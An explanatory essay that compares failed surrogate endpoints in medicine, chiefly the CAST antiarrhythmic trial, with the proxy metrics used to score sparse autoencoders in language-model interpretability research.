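# Surrogate endpoint failures in medicine and the quality metrics of sparse dictionaries

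## What are surrogate endpoints, and how are sparse dictionaries scored?

A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers measure in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, people take blood-pressure drugs to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but most patients won't have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counts strokes needs many patients and years of follow-up. Measuring blood pressure with a cuff takes a minute, so in many trials researchers measure that instead and infer the drug's effect on strokes and heart attacks.

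People who study the inner workings of language models have a similar difficulty. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned set. They hope that the parts match things the model represents, and that they can use the parts to find or change what the model is doing. But nobody has a list of what the model represents to check the parts against, and testing them on practical tasks is slow and must be repeated for each new task. Researchers therefore mostly use measures that are easier to compute: how few parts the SAE uses at a time, how closely it rebuilds the original activity, and how well another language model can describe each part.

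Surrogate endpoints can mislead doctors. In the CAST trial, for example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats tripled the death rate. The scores for sparse autoencoders might mislead in a similar way, but this is a conjecture to test against the evidence, not an established view in either field.

### Markers and outcomes in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health keep a joint glossary of the medical terms, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). It defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size on a scan are examples. A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. Trial methodologists also call this the final outcome, and *Surrogate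 endpoints in trials* gives death and health-related quality of life as examples.

A surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of the final outcome in a trial. Researchers expect it to predict benefit or harm, based on epidemiology, physiology or earlier trials. OMERACT's glossary entry *Surrogate Endpoint* gives the example of blood pressure reported in place of strokes and heart attacks. Blood pressure is always a biomarker, but it is a surrogate endpoint only when a trial uses it this way. Non-biological measures can also be surrogates. For example, a trial of a programme to improve heart health might count portions of fruit and vegetables instead of heart attacks.

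Between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and on how strictly one defines "surrogate", according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Surrogates are attractive because trials that use them are shorter and smaller and have more statistical power.

US regulators grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. It can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious disease, and regulators have then required further trials to confirm the benefit. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval without a further trial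 of that benefit, but only in the context for which it was validated.

For a marker to earn the top grade, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), require that it correlate strongly with the outcome and that a treatment's effect on the marker fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome. Blood pressure meets this standard for drugs that lower it, because researchers could pool many completed trials and compare the drugs' effects on blood pressure with their effects on patients' health. A new class of drug may have some other effect on the body that blood pressure readings don't capture, so the validation does not automatically carry over to it.

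### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates before passing the list on. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the research on sparse autoencoders, the list has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Later layers can use what earlier layers have computed about the text so far, such as its language or tone, only if the activations encode it. Each property encoded this way is called a feature.

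Early work that looked for features in a model's neurons, the units in its layers that each produce a single number, found that some neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a famous neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a model harder to read than it would be if, for example, one neuron fired only for French and another only for sarcasm.

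The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. If each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active on any token, the model can pack many of them into the same numbers with little interference. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

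$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the activation on one token, the $f_j$ are the feature directions, and the $a_j$ are their strengths, nearly all of them zero. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Any single neuron would then pick up a bit of many features.

Several groups now dispute how badly neurons mix concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron fires on inputs that look unrelated, a question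 about who wrote a certain Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it pushes the model towards the word "John" in both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. If these results hold up widely, the case for training a separate dictionary gets weaker, because plain neurons become a serious alternative.

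Most dictionary research starts from the superposition picture all the same, and tries to recover the directions $f_j$ from the activations alone. A basic sparse autoencoder has two halves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for these networks, give them as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most entries of $h$ can be exactly zero. Each entry is the activation of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of $W_D$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The terms $b_E$ and $b_D$ are fixed offsets that the network learns. The set of directions is the dictionary, which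 can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the entries of $x$. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' activations, which penalises the network for using many latents or using them strongly. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Trainers also hold each direction at a fixed length, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

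A toy case with invented numbers shows the trade. Take an activation with three entries, $x = (2.3,\ 1.5,\ 0.1)$, and ignore the offsets. Suppose the encoder switches on two latents out of a large dictionary. One has direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and activation 1, the other direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activation 2. The decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = 1 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$$

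Each entry is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, and the loss is 0.63. Another latent with direction $(0, 0, 1)$ and activation 0.1 would correct the last entry. It would reduce the error by 0.01 but raise the penalty by 0.02, so the loss would increase, and training pushes the network to leave that latent off. The missing 0.1 might be noise or something the model relies on, but the loss is the same in either case.

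### Sparsity and reconstruction scores

L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero activation on a token, averaged over many tokens. In the toy case it is 2. A lower L0 means a sparser code, and published work usually stays between about 20 and 200. The training penalty uses the sum of activations because a count has no slope for training to follow. But the sum is an imperfect substitute, and penalizing it also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this penalty with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. The essay *Faithful vs Interpretable Sparse Autoencoder Evals* describes the sum of activations as at best "a proxy for a proxy" of interpretability, and rates L0 as a very rough measure.

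Reconstruction error is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. The raw figure depends on how large the model's activations happen to be, so researchers compare it with the error they would make by always guessing the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues use explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

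$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than the constant guess. If the average squared error is 3 and the constant guess's is 10, the explained variance is 0.7.

A small error can still fall on the part of the activation that the model needs most. Loss recovered is meant to catch this. Researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at one layer, let the later layers carry on as usual, and record how well the model predicts the next token. They measure this by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

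$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after someone sets the activation to zero. With losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0 for the three, the score is $(2.3 - 12)/(2 - 12) = 0.97$.

That 0.97 overstates how good the dictionary is. Zeroing an activation damages the model so badly that $H_0$ is very large, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues report a real case, a 16-million-latent autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. With the reconstruction in place, though, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so they prefer to report the compute figure.

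Sparsity trades off against reconstruction, since more active latents make it easier to reconstruct the activation. Researchers proposing new designs therefore plot reconstruction against sparsity and claim progress when a new design reconstructs better than the old one at the same sparsity.

### The automated interpretability score

Neither L0 nor explained variance depends on whether a person could make sense of a latent. Having people read through thousands of latents costs too much, so researchers hand the reading to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues apply the following procedure to a sample of 1,000 latents, leaving out any that never fire:

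1. They run about two million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent activates.
2. For one latent, they pick the passages with the strongest activations, plus some others drawn at random with better odds for stronger activations, and highlight the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what sets the latent off.
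4. They assemble 14 fresh passages: two with very strong activations, two more drawn by strength, and ten picked at random. They shuffle them and remove the highlighting.
5. A language model acting as judge sees the description and the 14 passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
6. The share of correct predictions is the latent's score, and the average over latents is the dictionary's.

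If a latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge who always answers that it activates on none of the passages is right on 10 out of 14, or 0.71, without understanding anything. A score of 0.7 is therefore almost no evidence of understanding, and differences near the top of the range matter more than their size implies.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) also point out, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, that the method doesn't separate the quality of the description from the quality of the latent, so a clear latent with a clumsy description scores badly. A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" did well on an earlier version of the score because it covers every true case and the test barely penalized false ones. Finally,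 a latent can be easy to describe but useful to few people, such as one that fires on any token containing the letter A.

### Why researchers settled for proxies

All of these are proxy metrics, which stand in for the dictionary's usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the metrics' popularity to the lack of ground-truth labels for what a language model represents. If researchers had a list of the true features, they could count how many the dictionary contained. Instead, they optimise what they can compute from the activations alone, and hope that a network forced to reconstruct those activations from few features will learn the ones the model really uses.

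The hope is reasonable, but nothing guarantees it. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely large dictionary that uses one latent per token. It could store a separate direction for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly at an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table with no structure worth studying. Although real dictionaries are far from this extreme, it shows that sparsity and reconstruction are not goals in themselves. Gao and colleagues say explicitly that the goal is to find features useful for applications.

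The final outcome for a dictionary is then its usefulness on some task. Although nobody can observe the true features, researchers can test whether a dictionary helps with a task, usually within hours. This should be an advantage over medicine, where observing the final outcome can take years.

### What people use dictionaries for

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a review is positive. With a dictionary, the classifier takes the latents as input instead of the raw activations. In k-sparse probing, it may use only $k$ latents, often just one. Researchers choose them by comparing each latent's average activation on texts with and without the concept. A high score at $k = 1$ indicates that the dictionary has gathered the concept into a single latent. This is useful for interpreting the model, but someone who only wants an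 accurate detector has no reason to limit the number of latents.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. With a dictionary, researchers turn a chosen latent up or down and feed the result back into the model. In the best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at an artificially high level (The Cognitive Revolution, *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*).

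Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts and seldom on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good dictionary, this lowers the model's accuracy on exam questions about dangerous biology but not on other subjects. Exam accuracy is also a stand-in for whether the knowledge has been removed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

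Causal editing requires more precision because it must change one fact without changing related ones. The usual test is RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models). Researchers copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then check whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens (Cause) and how well the other attributes are preserved (Isolation).

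### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Evidence from such tasks can show whether dictionaries beat other methods, such as a probe on the raw activations. It can also show whether a dictionary with a better proxy score is more useful, and only this second question is about surrogates.

Whether dictionaries beat other methods is a separate question from whether their scores predict usefulness, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose three dictionaries have explained variances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and probes built on them detect spam with 80%, 84% and 88% accuracy, while an ordinary probe on the raw activations reaches 92%. Anyone who needs a spam detector would do better with the ordinary probe, but explained variance still ranks the dictionaries correctly, so a researcher trying to improve them could keep relying on it. If the accuracies were instead 95%, 93% and 95%, every dictionary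 would beat the ordinary probe, but explained variance would be useless for choosing among them. Similarly, a class of drugs can be less effective than surgery even though blood pressure reliably indicates which of the drugs prevents more strokes.

The two kinds of evidence also need different experiments. One good dictionary and a strong baseline, meaning a simpler method or a deliberately weakened dictionary, may be enough to find out whether dictionaries beat other methods. To find out whether a score predicts usefulness, researchers need to test many dictionaries with different scores on the same task. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues report both that baselines win on several tasks and that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably carry over to practical performance. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* tests prediction directly with 90 autoencoders trained on three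 language models, and finds only a weak positive agreement between their rankings by interpretability and by usefulness for steering.

A weak correlation may mean that the proxy is poor, or that the task score is too noisy for any proxy to predict. Medical trials can count deaths with some confidence, but scores for sparse dictionaries may be less reliable. Chanin audited the *SAEBench* metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them at their standard settings.

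## What went wrong in the CAST trial, and was it typical?

After a heart attack, many people have early, extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients often don't feel them. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with these beats were two to four times as likely to die, and that the link held among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Many died suddenly, when the heart's electrical activity broke down into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that pumps no blood.

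Several drugs could suppress the extra beats. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and NIH official, describes the doctors' reasoning in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Extra beats mean a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs suppress extra beats, so the drugs should prevent sudden deaths. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions based on this reasoning. Many thought testing the drugs in a trial would be unethical, because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

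There were reasons to doubt that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they affect the heart in so many other ways that the benefit might have been unrelated to extra beats. Trials of the other drugs had shown no significant benefit. But most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, so supporters of suppression could attribute the results to the trials' design.

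The experts also disagreed more than the prescribing suggested. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells Bennett Holman's reconstruction of a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held to decide whether trials of these drugs should count deaths or whether suppressing extra beats would be enough. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support, and by Holman's account he headed off critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression, although several of its own people said it did not guarantee that patients would benefit. Leefmann assumes this account is correct for the sake of argument, so it rests on Holman's research alone. If it is right, the surrogate's weakness was already known when regulators adopted it.

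### The pilot study and the run-in

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began planning a pilot study in 1982. Investigators randomly assigned 502 heart attack survivors to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each for a year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*. A drug counted as effective in a patient if it removed more than 70% of the extra beats and more than 90% of the runs of consecutive extra beats. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) gives success rates of 83% for flecainide, 66% for moricizine and 37% for placebo.

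More than a third of the placebo group "responded" because extra beats come and go by themselves. Within the year, 19% of the group died, developed heart failure or had a worse rhythm disturbance, and a doctor could have blamed any of these on a drug if the patient had been taking one. Doctors who watched only their own patients therefore had little chance of separating the drugs' effects from the course of the disease. The pilot was too small to show whether any drug changed the death rate, but it showed that the drugs suppressed the beats and that patients kept taking them, so the institute went ahead with the full trial.

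CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour with few or no symptoms, and had hearts that pumped less well than normal. Before randomisation, each patient went through a run-in, in which doctors gave one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine), adjusted the dose and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. According to the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients passed if they had at least 80% fewer extra beats and 90% fewer runs of them. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had passed. The investigators randomly assigned each patient who passed to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo.

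This design gave the suppression theory its best chance. A drug had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient in the comparison, so a failure to suppress them could not explain a bad result.

The run-in also selected healthier patients. Across CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 0.6 times the risk of arrhythmic death of those whose beats were hard to suppress. The placebo group's death rate in the first year was 3.9%, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies. A doctor in the 1980s could have correctly observed that patients who responded to the drugs outlived those who didn't. But the responders would probably have outlived the others without the drugs too, and only a comparison with placebo could show this.

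### The deaths

In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find in the interim results that patients on encainide and flecainide were dying faster than those on placebo. The trial stopped using both drugs that month. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on the two drugs, 33 (4.5%) had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 of 725 (1.2%) on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). Deaths from all causes numbered 56 (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Treating a hundred such patients for ten months led to between four and five additional deaths.

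The final analysis of the two drugs, published in 1991, covers 1,498 patients in slightly different groups, so its counts can't be combined with the earlier ones. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, a death rate about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Arrhythmias killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly a new heart attack followed by shock, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

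Patients on the drugs and patients on placebo had similar rates of non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks. Before the deaths, a doctor checking patients on the drugs for warning signs would have found a clean heart tracing and nothing else unusual.

Moricizine had not shown significant harm by then, so the investigators continued with it alone in a revised trial, CAST-II. They looked for patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the new rules, which required a weaker heart and a heart attack within the previous 90 days, and allowed higher doses. The investigators also added a placebo group to the run-in. In the original trial, everyone in the run-in had taken a drug, so there was no comparison group for deaths at that stage. Those deaths were also left out of the randomised results.

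The change mattered because moricizine did its harm during the run-in. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients starting the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who took placebo or nothing. Over the longer term, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. If CAST-II had kept the old run-in, moricizine might therefore have looked ineffective rather than harmful. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991 because they calculated that the chance of finding a survival benefit was under 8%.

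### How the drugs may have killed patients

According to the final report on encainide and flecainide, the mechanism was unknown. The leading explanation since then is re-entry, in which an electrical signal circles through the heart muscle instead of dying out. The drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the signal that makes the muscle contract. In healthy muscle the slowed signal still spreads evenly and dies out. In muscle that is short of blood, some patches already conduct badly. A slowed signal can stall at one of these patches, travel around it, and reach the far side when the tissue there is ready to fire again. The signal then keeps circling, and this can break up into fibrillation. So the drugs could remove the harmless-looking extra beats while making the heart more prone to fatal fibrillation.

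Experiments on dogs support this. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that when researchers cut off part of the heart's blood supply for ten minutes at a time, flecainide set off dangerous rhythms, usually fibrillation, at concentrations normally found in patients' blood. In dogs whose heart damage had healed, the concentration had to be about 20 times higher to have this effect.

Human evidence comes from a comparison within CAST. Some heart attacks leave a mark on the heart tracing called a Q wave. Those that don't tend to leave more living muscle that is short of blood. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, found that the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients without Q waves and by 1.7 in patients with them. This fits the theory, but the 8.7-fold increase is uncertain. The rates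 on the drugs were nearly the same, at 8.7% without Q waves and 7.8% with them. Most of the contrast comes from the placebo patients, whose rates were 1.0% and 4.6%. If about a quarter of the placebo patients had no Q wave, as in the trial overall, that 1.0% is about two people.

The deaths from shock may have had another cause. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*), which could make a new heart attack harder to survive. The drugs may also have built up to high levels in some patients (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

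### How many people died outside the trial?

Popular accounts sometimes use CAST to estimate a national death toll. One web page, *CAST When Certainty Kills*, puts it at about 9,000 Americans a year, which is roughly 200,000 users multiplied by the 4.7-percentage-point difference in mortality. The page also mistakenly pairs the 1989 deaths with the 1991 group sizes, but this changes the result little.

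The bigger problem with the estimate of the national death toll is that it assumes everyone taking the drugs resembled the patients in CAST, who had damaged hearts and had already had a heart attack. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports a manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. But Maloney also says that the drugs had become extremely popular for rhythm problems that start above the ventricles and for benign extra beats, so many users were quite unlike the trial's patients. The true toll may well have been in the thousands, but we can't calculate it from the trial without knowing how many users were like those patients.

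### Did doctors stretch the result too far?

*Preliminary report* said that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients. But guidelines soon advised against flecainide and related drugs for almost anyone with a structural heart abnormality, including thickening or inherited disease of the heart muscle. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argue that no relevant data supported extending the results to these patients.

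Karakasis and colleagues make the same case based on who was in the trial. Only about a fifth of the patients had hearts that pumped normally. More than a third had not had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed, so many probably still had heart muscle short of blood, which is when flecainide is most dangerous. A patient today with stable heart disease, opened arteries and a heart that pumps well differs from most of the patients in the trial.

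Several newer studies had similar findings. Tsiachris and colleagues describe one by Burnham and co-workers, who followed people with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Over three years, 9.1% of those on flecainide died, compared with 19.3% of those on other rhythm drugs. A larger study of 3,445 patients on flecainide or a closely related drug found no excess deaths overall, but patients with obstructed arteries did much worse than similar patients on the rhythm drug sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.8.

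None of this proves that flecainide is safe. Doctors in these studies chose who got it, and since CAST they have been taught not to give it to sicker patients. A halving of mortality is more than one would expect from a rhythm drug, and it probably largely reflects that choice. The comparison drugs also have dangers, so doing better than they do doesn't show that flecainide is better than placebo. CAST showed this kind of evidence to be unreliable, so it would be odd to use it to overturn the trial. Both reviews recommend new prospective studies, and Karakasis and colleagues say the present evidence can suggest hypotheses but doesn't justify changing practice.

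Even so, the reappraisals suggest that whether suppressing extra beats is a good surrogate depends on the drug and the patient. In some people, extra beats are so frequent that they weaken the heart by themselves. Tsiachris and colleagues cite a series of 20 such patients in whom flecainide cut extra beats from 36% of all heartbeats to 10%. The share of blood that the heart pumped out with each beat rose from 37% to 49%, and nobody died suddenly. The series is tiny and had no control group, and pumping strength is itself a surrogate. But if the result holds, suppressing extra beats with flecainide helps these patients, even though it raises the risk of death in patients like those in CAST. The corresponding question for a dictionary score is which tasks and autoencoder designs it has been checked on.

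### Other failures and successes

The trial most similar to CAST is SWORD, which tested d-sotalol in patients with a past heart attack and a weak heart. Unlike the CAST drugs, which act on sodium channels, d-sotalol acts on potassium channels. According to Lane and Tinker, the investigators stopped the trial early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. The assumption that a drug against arrhythmias must prevent deaths from them failed for this mechanism too.

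Cholesterol has a more mixed record. *Surrogate End Points, Health Outcomes, and the Drug-Approval Process* (Psaty, Weiss and colleagues, 1999) reviewed trials of drugs for high cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar. Men who took clofibrate, an early cholesterol drug, had 20% less heart disease than men who didn't, as a doctor would have expected from their cholesterol readings. But their risk of dying from any cause was 44% higher. The drug evidently did some harm that didn't show up in either cholesterol readings or heart disease rates.

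Partly because of clofibrate, the FDA encouraged companies to run long trials of statins, the next class of cholesterol drugs, and to count heart attacks and other major events. Those trials showed large benefits in people with and without existing heart disease, the opposite of the result for clofibrate, which also lowered cholesterol. Some of the benefit may come from other effects, because statins also reduce inflammation and stabilise the deposits in arteries. A trial of one class of drug can't separate these effects from the effect of lowering cholesterol.

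Blood sugar is a better surrogate for some outcomes than for others. In one large British trial, intensive treatment of type 2 diabetes reduced damage to small blood vessels but not to large ones, and large-vessel disease kills far more people with diabetes. Tolbutamide lowers blood sugar, so a regulator who looked only at that measure would have approved it, but an earlier American trial found that it raised the risk of cardiovascular death by a factor of 2.6 (interval 1.3 to 5.3).

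Blood pressure has a better record as a surrogate. In a trial of older people with high blood pressure, the yearly rate of strokes and coronary disease was 1.87 per hundred patients on treatment and 2.71 on placebo. But Psaty and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of three treatments that all lowered blood pressure. Low-dose diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water, reduced coronary disease by 28%. High-dose diuretics reduced it by 1% and beta-blockers by 7%, neither distinguishable from zero. So the dose can matter as well as the drug, at least for this outcome. Psaty and colleagues conclude that it is safest to extrapolate from a tested drug to a very similar one, and so surrogates are "most likely valid where least needed".

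A marker can predict survival well in one type of cancer and poorly in another. Progression-free survival is the time a patient lives before the tumour grows or spreads. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes it as highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but of little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on this marker, then withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on survival.

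### How many surrogates have good evidence behind them?

We can't tell from cases like these how often surrogates fail, because writers retell the worst ones and people discover a failure only if someone runs a trial that measures the final outcome. CAST nearly didn't happen, and without it doctors might still consider flecainide a success.

Systematic reviews are better evidence of whether CAST was typical. The Institute for Progress cites one from 2024 that covered 37 surrogate markers in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis relating a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. For cancer, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation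 between the surrogate and overall survival.

For most of the 37 markers, nobody has published the pooled analysis needed to tell whether they mislead doctors, and a weak correlation can also come from having few trials to compare. These numbers therefore don't show that 34 of the 37 are misleading. CAST was unusual because the harm was so large and because someone measured it. Relying on a marker that nobody had tested against deaths was common then and still is.

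Regulators sometimes approve a drug even when trial data don't support the surrogate endpoint. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA's own statisticians had found no association in the main trials between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition. The manufacturer later took the drug off the market.

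Validating a surrogate properly is slow. In 2013, researchers began working to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. They needed no new trials, because doctors had been measuring bone density in such trials for decades, but the FDA did not qualify it until December 2025.

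## Why can a marker predict an outcome and still fail as its substitute?

Bone density misled researchers decades before the FDA qualified it as a surrogate in 2025. Women with low bone density break bones more often, and sodium fluoride makes bones denser. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets describes a trial in which 202 postmenopausal women took either fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the top of the thighbone. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo.

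Bone density predicts fractures because women with dense bones differ from women with thin ones. A drug that makes a woman's bones denser won't necessarily make them as strong as bones that were dense to begin with.

### One arrangement that works and four that fail

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), classified these failures using diagrams with arrows between the disease, the marker, the outcome and the treatment. A marker has the best chance of working as a substitute when the disease harms patients only through the marker and the treatment acts only on that path. Any effect the treatment has on the outcome then shows up in the marker first. Their diagrams also show four arrangements in which the marker fails.

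Sometimes a marker isn't on the causal path from the disease to the outcome, but predicts the outcome because both depend on something else. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) attributes both the low cell count and the infection of the baby to the amount of virus in the mother's body. Giving the mother interleukin-2 late in pregnancy could raise her cell count without protecting the baby.

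A disease can also cause harm through several pathways, while the treatment blocks only the one that includes the marker. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced a stronger response than Aventis Pasteur's in two antibodies that researchers considered leading markers. But it prevented 58% of cases, while Aventis Pasteur's prevented 85%. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine contained other parts of the bacterium, so it probably provoked immune responses that the two antibody tests didn't measure. The antibodies it produced may also have lasted longer.

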